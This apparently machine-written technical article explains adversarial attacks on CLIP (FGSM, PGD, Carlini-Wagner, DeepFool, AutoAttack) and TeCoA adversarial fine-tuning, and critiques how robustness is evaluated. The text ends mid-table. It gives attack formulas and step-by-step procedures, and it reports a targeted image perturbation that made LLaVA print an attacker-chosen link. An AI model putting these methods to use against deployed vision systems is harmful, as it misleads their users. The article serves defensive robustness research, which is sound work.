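# Adversarial training for vision-language models like CLIP: reported robustness gains and how fairly they are measured

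## How CLIP classifies images and what it means to attack it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021, is a neural network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Because category names are text, CLIP can sort images into categories it never learned to label. Developers use it both as a classifier and as the visual part of larger systems. An attacker can make CLIP mislabel an image nearly every time by changing the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The main remedy is adversarial training, which means training the model on such altered images, and dozens of papers since late 2022 report gains from applying it to CLIP. How meaningful those gains are depends on which attacks the researchers ran, how large a change they allowed and which models they used for comparison.

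### Two encoders and a list of class names

CLIP consists of an image encoder, φ, and a text encoder, ψ. Each turns its input into a vector, called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so one can compare an image directly with a sentence. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs, in batches of 32,768. The training method, contrastive pretraining, requires no category labels. Minimizing its loss raises the similarity between an image and its own text and lowers the similarity between that image and the other 32,767 texts in the batch.

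Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. To build a classifier for K classes, a user writes one sentence per class, tₖ = "A photo of a {class name}", and computes its embedding once. The prediction for an image x is the class whose sentence has the highest cosine with the image:

prediction(x) = arg max over k = 1, …, K of cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))

This procedure is called zero-shot classification because the model labels a dataset without having trained on any examples from it. The best of the original CLIP models reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

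CLIP converts cosines into probabilities by multiplying them by a scale factor, about 100 in the models distributed through OpenAI's *CLIP* code repository, and applying the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.27 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.25 with "a photo of a cat". The scaled scores are 27 and 25. Since e² is about 7.4, the probabilities are 7.4/8.4, or 88%, for the dog and 12% for the cat. A difference of 0.02 between two cosines can therefore produce a confident prediction. An attacker who lowers the dog cosine by 0.011 and raises the cat cosine by 0.011 changes the label to cat.

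The class list is part of this classifier, just as the weights are. The classifier may still label an altered photograph of a beagle correctly when the alternatives are "cat" and "car", but mislabel it when the list contains thirty other breeds.

### The perturbation budget

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, give the definition in its usual form. For an image x with true class y, an adversarial image z satisfies

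arg max over k of cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ)) ≠ y,  ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε,  z ∈ I

where I is the set of valid images. In words: CLIP predicts a wrong class, the change stays within a budget ε, and every pixel value remains in the permitted range, usually 0 to 1. One can also turn the problem round and look for the smallest change that causes an error, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) does in its formal statement. Work on CLIP mostly fixes ε and counts the errors.

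Researchers usually measure the change with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of its absolute entries. Ordinary digital images store each pixel's red, green and blue intensities as whole numbers from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 1/255 allows each color channel to move one level up or down, and budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 allow two, four and eight levels. A channel with the value 120 can become anything from 119 to 121 under the smallest budget and from 112 to 128 under the largest, which is about 3% of the full range in either direction.

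Such small steps are enough because the attacker can take all of them at once. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP, has 150,528 channel values. The attacker moves each value by ε in whichever direction raises the model's loss, so the tiny increases add up without cancelling. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of all the gradient entries.

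The budget ε differs between lines of work. Schlarmann and colleagues describe 4/255 as standard for ImageNet, while many CLIP evaluations use 1/255 and older research on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, settled on 8/255. A robustness figure is therefore nearly meaningless without its ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift every value by more than half the range can turn any picture into uniform gray, so asking whether a model is robust only makes sense if ε is capped.

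The budget is one part of a threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that norm-bounded changes are a poor match for real threats. They defend testing with them because a model that fails will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too, although passing doesn't show that a model withstands those attacks.

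Most evaluations of classifiers use untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model outputs any wrong label, even if it only mistakes a German shepherd for a Doberman. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one particular wrong output. Evaluations usually assume a white-box attack, which uses the model's weights and gradients. This assumption is realistic for CLIP because anyone can download the weights.

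### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. Leaving an image unchanged is always within the budget, so images that the model already gets wrong count as wrong in both measures, and true robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Readers need both numbers because a useless classifier that gives every image the same answer would lose no accuracy under attack.

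For undefended CLIP, the two differ greatly. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports the following percentages for ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models, against an attack of ten gradient steps at ε = 1/255.

| Dataset | Content | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | general objects | 85.7 | 14.7 |
| OxfordPets | cat and dog breeds | 87.4 | 1.0 |
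| Food101 | dishes | 83.9 | 0.7 |
| Flowers102 | flower species | 65.5 | 1.1 |
| SUN397 | scenes | 58.5 | 1.1 |
| StanfordCars | car models | 52.0 | 0.0 |
| EuroSAT | satellite images | 42.6 | 0.0 |
| DTD | textures | 40.6 | 3.0 |
| FGVCAircraft | aircraft models | 20.1 | 0.0 |

The unweighted mean falls from 59.6% to 2.4%, with a change of one brightness level.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

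True robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no permitted change produces a wrong label. Nobody can check every permitted change, and random sampling can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs, where a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. Evaluators therefore run an attack, which is a guided search for an image with a high loss. A successful search shows that the model is vulnerable on that image, but a failed one could mean either that the model is robust there or that the search was not good enough. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value for the images tested.

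The bound can be quite loose. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network several times at a budget of 8/255, keeping its weights fixed. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% after an attack with a single gradient step, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty.

Different attacks can also succeed on different images. If each of two attacks leaves 50 of 100 images correctly classified, but only 40 are classified correctly under both, robust accuracy is at most 40%. AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, therefore counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) gives this variation across images as one reason to combine methods that look equally strong on average.

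This complicates comparisons between defenses, because a defense that happens to obstruct the evaluator's attack more than another does will have a looser bound and look better, regardless of which is more robust. A lead of four points is no larger than the difference in accuracy between attacking Mądry's network with seven steps and with twenty. Provable lower bounds would settle such cases, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that randomized smoothing, the common way to obtain them, usually covers only changes too small for the eye to detect and requires a great deal of computation.

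### Attackers who know the defense

Access to the weights does not guarantee a good attack. If a defense cleans up each image before CLIP classifies it, an evaluator who computes gradients for CLIP alone may find that the attack fails. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defense, would include the cleaning step in the gradient computation. If that step has no usable derivative, the attacker can substitute an approximate one, a technique from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018).

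Those three researchers examined nine defenses from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead attacks and make it look robust when it isn't. They broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. Researchers then began to run adaptive attacks on their own defenses, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen newer defenses they tested, almost all of which had already undergone some adaptive evaluation. They used only known techniques, fitted by hand to each defense, and concluded that this work cannot be automated.

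When a defense changes only CLIP's weights, a standard white-box attack already targets the whole defense. This makes evaluation easier, but Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the same attack that produced the training images tends to overstate robustness. When a defense alters the image or the prediction at test time, it is much easier to run an attack that fails to account for the defense.

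### Adversarial training

Adversarial training came through this period better than its rivals. The two defenses in the 2018 study that did not rely on masked gradients were both forms of it. Mądry and colleagues state its objective as a minimization with a maximization inside:

min_θ E( max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) )

Here θ stands for the model's weights, δ for the change to the image, E for the average over training images x with labels y, and L for the loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. In the dog-and-cat example, it is 0.13 before the attack and rises to 2.13 if the attacker swaps the two cosines. The inner maximization is the attack on each image, and the outer minimization fits the weights to the worst images the attack finds. For CLIP, θ usually includes only the image encoder's weights, and the text embeddings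 of the class names stay fixed.

One training step runs as follows.

1. The training program draws a batch of images with their labels and holds the current weights still.
2. It adds a small random change to each image, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and moves every pixel value a short way in the direction that raises the loss. It then clips the result back into the budget and the valid range, and repeats this several times. Schlarmann and colleagues use ten repetitions.
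3. It now holds the attacked images still, computes the gradient of the loss on them with respect to the weights, and updates the weights to lower that loss.
4. It discards the attacked images. The weights have changed, so the next batch needs a fresh attack.

Each update with ten attack steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary training update. The total is still modest for CLIP because fine-tuning is short. Schlarmann and colleagues go through ImageNet twice and estimate that this takes about 0.2% of the computation used for CLIP's original training.

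Step 3 might not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst image changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, guarantees that it does if the loss is smooth and step 2 finds the exact maximum. Training real networks meets neither condition, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in their experiments. The quality of the attack in step 2 mattered a good deal. Networks trained with a single-step attack at a large budget fitted the narrow set of images that this attack generates and had no robustness against a multi-step attack.

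### Why CLIP is a special case

An ordinary classifier is tested on the same classes it was trained on, but CLIP is valuable because it can handle classes that nobody specified beforehand, so researchers want it to be robust on those too. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022) first posed this problem and introduced the fine-tuning method TeCoA. The usual test is to fine-tune CLIP on attacked images from one dataset, often ImageNet, and then attack it on many others, with class names that weren't used in fine-tuning. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) uses 16 datasets, including ImageNet, that range from pets and cars to satellite images and medical slides. It also reports that fine-tuned models are more accurate than the original CLIP on clean images from the fine-tuning dataset but less accurate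 on other datasets, a sign of overfitting. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of these defenses, argues that standard adversarial training does damage because it disrupts the match between image and text embeddings established in pretraining.

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which answer questions about images, also use CLIP's image encoder and pass its output to a language model. Their developers left the encoder's weights unchanged, so both models share its vulnerability to attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues found that with the original encoder, LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, fell from 74.5% to 2.9% at a budget of 2/255 and to zero at 4/255. In a targeted attack at 4/255, a picture of a busy street made LLaVA print a web link chosen by the attacker instead of a description.

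A robust encoder could in principle replace the original in a model like LLaVA without retraining the language model, but the fine-tuning would have to preserve more than zero-shot classification needs. Zero-shot classification uses cosine similarity, which depends only on an embedding's direction, while LLaVA also uses its length. Fine-tuning can therefore leave CLIP's zero-shot predictions unchanged and still make LLaVA's answers worse.

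## The attacks used to measure robustness

Attacks on CLIP differ in what quantity they are meant to increase, how their steps are chosen, and whether the evaluator sets the size of the change beforehand. Most use logits, the scores zₖ that a classifier passes to the softmax. In the earlier example, the logits were 27 for the dog and 25 for the cat.

### FGSM: one signed step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once, then moves every channel value by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss:

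x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The loss L is normally the same negative log-probability as in adversarial training, called the cross-entropy.

Goodfellow and colleagues justified this single step by analyzing a linear model. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, moving each input by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by εmn. For an image with 150,528 channel values and ε = 1/255, εn is about 590. Suppose the cosine similarity CLIP gives between an image and "dog" exceeds the one for "cat" by 0.02. To first order, FGSM closes that gap if the average absolute value of the gap's gradient is 0.02 ÷ 590, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, per channel value.

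Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the gradient entries in this example had the same magnitude, randomly shifting each value up or down would typically change the gap by about 0.00005. This is 388 times less than the change from the attack, because 388 is the square root of 150,528, the number of values in the image.

The calculation is exact for a linear classifier but only an estimate for a deep network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear explanation directly and reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network, which is significantly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The gap between dog and cat may therefore close sooner than the estimate suggests, or not close at all.

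FGSM alone cannot support a claim of robustness, because a failed attack rules out only one of an enormous number of permitted images. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that FGSM produced an error rate of only 63–69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels. About a third of the images were still classified correctly, and increasing the budget sixteenfold made little difference.

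FGSM results are even less reliable when the model was trained on FGSM images. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a digit classifier's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they used FGSM for both training and testing. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images, then measured its robustness with both FGSM and the paper's own, more precise attack. The FGSM test exaggerated the benefit of training and did not detect a loss of robustness after the first pass through the data.

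### PGD: small steps with a projection

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the repeated small-step attack that adversarial training uses to generate its images. Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AGFT*, a recent fine-tuning method for CLIP, give the usual version:

x₀ = x + u, with each entry of u drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε]

xₛ₊₁ = Π(xₛ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₛ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the image back within the budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the projection clips each value separately. For example, with a budget of four levels, a channel value of 120 must stay between 116 and 124. If the random start puts the value at 122, the step size is one level and the gradient is positive three times in a row, the value moves to 123, then 124, then 125, and the projection brings it back to 124. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step takes the value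 to 123. FGSM can't make this correction because it computes the gradient only once.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at images that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. Based on these results, they conjectured that no other attack based on the loss gradient would find much better maxima, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist.

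That conjecture hasn't held up as a general rule for evaluation. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* traces many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. It also warns against judging an attack by its number of iterations, because the loss usually levels off after a few iterations. The label "PGD-20", which Cui and colleagues use for a 20-step test, therefore indicates less about the attack's strength than it seems to.

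The step size deserves as much attention, especially at the small budgets common in work on CLIP. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) runs one of its main comparisons with ten steps, a budget of 1/255 and a step size of 1/255. Without a random start, such an attack can only leave each channel value unchanged or shift it up or down by exactly 1/255. A smaller step would let it reach the values in between.

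### Carlini-Wagner: a loss that tracks the label

The altered image with the highest cross-entropy may not be one the model misclassifies. Suppose an attack can reach two altered images of a dog. For the first, the model gives the dog a probability of 0.45 and two other classes 0.275 each, so the label is still correct and the cross-entropy is 0.80. For the second, it gives the dog 0.48 and the cat 0.50, so the label is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.73. An attack that keeps the image with the highest cross-entropy would choose the first, which the model still classifies correctly.

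Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's 2017 attack avoids this by using the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival:

CW(x, y) = max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z_y

The value is positive exactly when the model is wrong. In the dog-and-cat example, it starts at −2, and the attack succeeds once it rises above zero.

Using the margin as the attack's loss also helps against very confident models. The gradient of the cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients, and the weights shrink towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. CLIP multiplies cosine similarities by 100, so if the correct class leads the only other class by 0.1 in cosine similarity, the other class has a probability of about 0.00005. A signed step ignores the size of the gradient, so small gradients don't hinder the attack until the computer rounds them to zero and the attack has no direction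 to follow. In *Reliable evaluation*, PGD on the cross-entropy was ineffective against one CIFAR-10 model because nearly every gradient entry was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes none of the model's decisions, made the attack work.

The choice of loss can matter more than the choice of optimizer. Across the 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness in that comparison, the best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.8% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.4% with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Replacing PGD with a better optimizer and keeping the same loss lowered each figure by only about one percentage point.

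In its original ℓ2 form, the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a small change without a fixed budget. It minimizes the squared length of the change plus a constant c times the remaining margin,

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ, 0)

and searches over c for the value that gives the smallest successful change. Papers on CLIP often mean something else by "CW". Liu and colleagues, for example, adapt the margin loss to the ℓ∞ norm and a fixed budget of 1/255, which makes their results comparable with PGD at the same budget. A figure from the original attack would be comparable only if it came with a distance.

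### DeepFool: the distance to the boundary

DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, also looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It starts from a case with an exact solution. If a two-class classifier decides by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary is a flat surface at a distance of |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂ from the image, and the shortest way across is straight towards it. A neural network's boundaries are curved, so DeepFool replaces them with flat approximations and repeats the calculation:

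1. For every class k other than the predicted class ŷ, it computes the difference in scores, fₖ′ = zₖ − z_ŷ, and the gradient of that difference, wₖ′.
2. It estimates the distance to each class's boundary as |fₖ′| / ‖wₖ′‖₂ and picks the nearest class, l.
3. It moves the image by (|f_l′| / ‖w_l′‖₂²) · w_l′, which would land exactly on the boundary if the boundary were flat.
4. If the label hasn't changed, it returns to step 1 from the new image. Otherwise it stops and adds up the moves.

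The procedure ends by multiplying the perturbation by 1.02, which moves the image just past the boundary. It usually needed fewer than three rounds. CLIP's factor of 100 does not affect the procedure because the factor cancels in the ratio.

In the ℓ∞ version, the estimated distance is |fₖ′| divided by the sum of the absolute gradient entries. In the dog-and-cat example, the gap is 0.02 and the absolute gradient entries average 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ and sum to 5.1, so the estimated distance is 0.02 ÷ 5.1 = 1/255. This is the same calculation as in the FGSM example, but solved for ε instead of the gradient.

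DeepFool continues until the label changes, so it succeeds on nearly every image for nearly every model. A 100% success rate is therefore uninformative about robustness unless the evaluator also reports how much each image was changed or counts only changes below a cap. With FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, the evaluator instead fixes ε and reports the accuracy that remains.

Individual distances are easy to convert into accuracies if they use the same norm as the budget. Suppose a model classifies five images correctly and an ℓ∞ attack finds distances of 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 2.5 and 6 brightness levels. Robust accuracy is then at most 60% at 1/255, 40% at 2/255 and 20% at 4/255. These accuracies can't be worked out from the mean distance of 2.2 levels, because a model with all five images at 2.2 levels would have the same mean but 100% robust accuracy at 2/255 and zero at 4/255.

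These distances are upper bounds, because DeepFool picks the nearest approximate boundary at each round and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change that fools the network, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge. Still, on four networks for digits and CIFAR-10, FGSM needed ℓ∞ changes two to three times as large as DeepFool's. The comparison is a little rough, since the FGSM figure is the single budget that fooled 90% of the images and the DeepFool figure is an average over images.

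### APGD and the difference-of-logits ratio

AutoAttack was designed to remove PGD's tuning choices. Its main component, Auto-PGD (APGD), takes the same kind of signed step as PGD but adjusts the step size during the run, so the evaluator chooses only the number of iterations.

APGD begins with a step of 2ε, which is large enough to cross the whole permitted range. Each update combines 75% of the new projected step with 25% of the previous movement. At set checkpoints, which fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a run of 100, the algorithm halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

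- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the best loss so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there either.

After halving its step size, APGD resumes the search from the best image found so far, so a run begins with a broad exploration and ends with a local search. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 models. Most of the exceptions were defenses that appeared to mask gradients, where a large step of 2ε worked best because it acts more like a random search.

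*Reliable evaluation* pairs APGD with a new loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ is the largest logit and z₍₃₎ the third largest. The numerator is the Carlini-Wagner margin. The denominator makes the loss independent of the scale of the logits, so a defense can't weaken the attack just by multiplying its outputs by a large constant. For logits of 27, 25 and 20, the loss is −2/7, and it is the same for the unscaled cosines 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20.

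A targeted version pushes towards one chosen wrong class t:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

An evaluator runs targeted APGD on several of the most likely wrong classes, targeting one class per run. Any wrong label counts as a success, even if it isn't the target. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD found more errors than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models, even though the untargeted version had five random restarts.

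### AutoAttack: four attacks in turn

The standard ensemble consists of the following attacks, all with fixed settings.

1. APGD on the cross-entropy makes one run of 100 iterations.
2. APGD on the targeted DLR loss makes nine runs of 100 iterations, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image.
3. FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Like DeepFool it uses flat approximations of the boundary, but it also pulls the image back towards the original after crossing. The targeted version in AutoAttack considers the same number of classes, nine, which avoids computing a gradient for every class on a long list.
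4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes square regions of the image at random, looks at the model's scores and keeps a change if it helps. It may query the model 5,000 times per image.

FAB returns a distance, so AutoAttack counts the attack as successful only if that distance is within the budget. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

*Reliable evaluation* applied the ensemble to 49 published models that have no random components. For all but one, it measured a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The table shows why the combination is useful, giving the percentage of images that four CIFAR-10 networks still classified correctly at budgets of about 8/255. One is the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Of the other three, one uses adversarial interpolation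 training, one replaces the softmax cross-entropy loss, and one has "k-winners-take-all" layers, which pass on only their largest activations and so make the network's output jump abruptly. The untargeted DLR attack is not part of the standard ensemble.

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, untargeted DLR | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
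| PGD training | 87.1 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Interpolation training | 90.3 | 71.4 | 49.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 |
| Replacement loss | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 31.3 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

For the PGD-trained network, the gradient attacks all give accuracies within two points of each other. For the network with the replacement loss, the cross-entropy attack alone would have given an accuracy of 89.5% instead of zero. FAB failed completely on the k-winners-take-all network, where Square was the most effective attack. Even AutoAttack's 18.5% was too high for that network, because a longer Square run with 10,000 queries and ten restarts reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. *Reliable evaluation* therefore recommends the ensemble as a minimum test for new defenses, without claiming that it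 is the strongest possible attack.

### When "AutoAttack" means two attacks

Some papers use the name "AutoAttack" for only part of the ensemble. Liu and colleagues, whose May 2026 paper proposes a defense that adjusts CLIP's image and text prompts for each input, report results for an "AutoAttack ensemble" of APGD-CE and APGD-DLR. They name both components and say they chose this version partly to reduce computation. Their defense averages its predictions over 32 altered copies of each image, so the 5,000 queries used by Square, one of the omitted attacks, would alone require 160,000 passes through the image encoder for each image on which the attack fails.

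How much the shortcut distorts a result depends on the defense. For the PGD-trained network in the table, the two untargeted APGD attacks give a robust accuracy of at most 44.8%, less than a percentage point above the full ensemble's figure. A CLIP model may well behave similarly if ordinary adversarial training changed only its weights. For the network with interpolation training, the same two attacks could give a figure as high as 49.4%, compared with 36.5% under AutoAttack, mainly because the targeted attacks are missing. Papers that report "APGD-DLR" should therefore specify whether the attack was targeted. Leaving out Square is riskier for a defense that obstructs gradients, since Square is the only one of the four attacks that doesn't need them.

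The defense of Liu and colleagues poses another problem because its altered copies are random. For randomized defenses, *Reliable evaluation* drops FAB and uses untargeted losses, much as Liu and colleagues do, but it keeps Square and averages 20 gradients at every APGD step. Liu and colleagues don't mention averaging gradients in their two-attack test, although they average up to four in a separate PGD test.

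One of Liu and colleagues' results suggests that the pair of attacks was not very effective against their defense. On DTD, a dataset of textures, the defense has a robust accuracy of 38.95% under ten-step PGD at 1/255 and exactly the same accuracy under the supposedly stronger pair. The pair lowered the accuracy of the four competing prompt-tuning methods by two to seven points. Liu and colleagues conclude from the test that a badly chosen PGD step size did not produce the gain. The test does address that concern, but it is weaker evidence against gradient masking.

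### Datasets with two classes

Some datasets used in zero-shot evaluations of CLIP have too few classes for the DLR loss. The untargeted loss needs at least three classes because its denominator contains the third-largest logit, and the targeted loss needs at least four. PCAM, one of the 15 datasets that Cui and colleagues use, has only two classes, microscope images of tissue with a tumor and without one.

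Using the second-largest logit instead doesn't solve the problem. With two classes, the numerator and denominator would then be equal for every correctly classified image, so the loss would be −1 and its gradient zero.

In principle, leaving out the DLR attack weakens the evaluation on PCAM very little. With two classes, the cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(−(z_y − z_other))), which rises whenever the margin z_y − z_other shrinks. The cross-entropy and Carlini-Wagner losses therefore give the same signed gradient step, unless the model is so confident that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Running APGD on the Carlini-Wagner margin as well guards against that, and FAB and Square also work with two classes. But this is no longer the standard ensemble, so a paper that reports an average over 15 datasets including PCAM should state which attacks it used on PCAM.

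## Fine-tuning on attacked images and class names

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) applies adversarial training to CLIP's image encoder, using the text of class names as the training signal. It appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Many later methods for CLIP modify TeCoA's loss, and nearly all use TeCoA as a baseline.

### The loss and the training step

TeCoA uses one fixed text embedding per class, t₁, …, t_K, as in zero-shot classification. *TIMA* (2024), a later method that builds on TeCoA, gives the sentence as "This is a photo of {class name}". For an attacked image x′ of class y, the loss is

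L(x′, y) = −log [ exp(s · cos(φ(x′), t_y)) / Σₖ exp(s · cos(φ(x′), tₖ)) ]

where s is CLIP's scale factor of about 100. This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a classifier whose last layer consists of text embeddings. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, print the formula without s. Taken literally, their version would cap the probability of the correct class at about 0.7% for 1,000 classes, even with a cosine of 1 for the right name and −1 for all the others, so a working implementation needs the factor.

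As in any adversarial training, PGD changes the pixels to raise L, and the optimizer then changes the image encoder's weights to lower it. The gradient shows what the weight update does to an embedding. If u is the image embedding scaled to length 1 and pₖ is the probability the model gives to class k, then

∂L/∂u = s · (Σₖ pₖ tₖ − t_y)

A step against this gradient moves u towards the correct class name and away from the other names, in proportion to their predicted probabilities. In the dog-and-cat example, the cat has a probability of 12% for the clean image, and the gradient is 12 · (t_cat − t_dog). After the attack swaps the two cosines, the cat's probability is 88% and the gradient is 88 · (t_cat − t_dog), about seven times as large.

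The original TeCoA model for ViT-B/32 was trained with a perturbation budget of 1/255, two PGD steps per image and ten passes through the training data, according to a comparison by Schlarmann and colleagues. A two-step attack is weak by evaluation standards, but it keeps each update to about three times the computation of an ordinary one, compared with eleven times for a ten-step attack.

### Why class names and not class numbers

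Ordinary adversarial training uses one-hot labels, which represent class 417, for example, as a list of zeros with a single 1 in position 417. In the poster *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context*, Mao and Yang (2023), two of TeCoA's developers, argue that robustness learned this way covers only the training task, and that the structure of language lets robustness carry over to new tasks.

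A classifier trained on one-hot labels has one learned row of weights per class in its last layer, so it has no row for a class that was absent from training. If the classifier uses text embeddings instead, any new class name has an embedding, and related names have similar ones. Training that keeps attacked images of beagles close to "beagle" should therefore also keep them fairly close to "dog" or "hound", even if neither word appears in the training labels. How far this extends has to be tested, since some images, such as a satellite image of a river, have no obvious neighbor among ImageNet's classes.

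*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* tested this by fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet and attacking it on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Robust accuracy rose by an average of more than 31 points over the original CLIP. The original gets almost every attacked image wrong, so the final robust accuracy was probably in the thirties. Mao and Yang's poster lists a smaller average improvement of 24% over 16 datasets, with no explanation for the difference.

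The same experiments compared fine-tuning, which changes the encoder's weights, with visual prompt tuning, which freezes them and learns a small addition to the encoder's input that is the same for every image. Visual prompt tuning was more effective when training used no text, and fine-tuning was more effective with text guidance. A plausible reason is that changing millions of weights to fit arbitrary class numbers destroys much of what CLIP learned in pretraining, while a small prompt can't do as much damage. Once the text embeddings keep the image embeddings near their original positions, fine-tuning's ability to change more parameters becomes an advantage.

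The budget in these experiments was small. *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023), which trains an image model against fixed text embeddings from CLIP, objects that TeCoA had only been shown to work under "extremely tiny adversarial noise". Waseda and colleagues later ran TeCoA with a budget of 4/255, four times the original, on ViT-B/16, a CLIP model that uses smaller image patches than ViT-B/32. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, its robust accuracy was 32.8% on ImageNet and averaged 21.8% on 16 other datasets. The method still works at this larger budget, but it misclassifies most attacked images from datasets it was not trained on.

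### The cost on clean images

In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) retrained TeCoA with ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with an attack budget of 1/255. They also fine-tuned CLIP on the same photographs without attacks. The table shows their results alongside the clean accuracies Fu and Zhang report for the original ViT-B/32. All values are percentages, and the last column is accuracy under 100-step PGD at 1/255.

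| Dataset | Original CLIP, clean | Fine-tuned without attacks, clean | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 85.7 | 78.7 | 70.7 | 52.9 |
| OxfordPets | 87.4 | 81.0 | 61.8 | 34.4 |
| Food101 | 83.9 | 47.1 | 33.6 | 14.4 |
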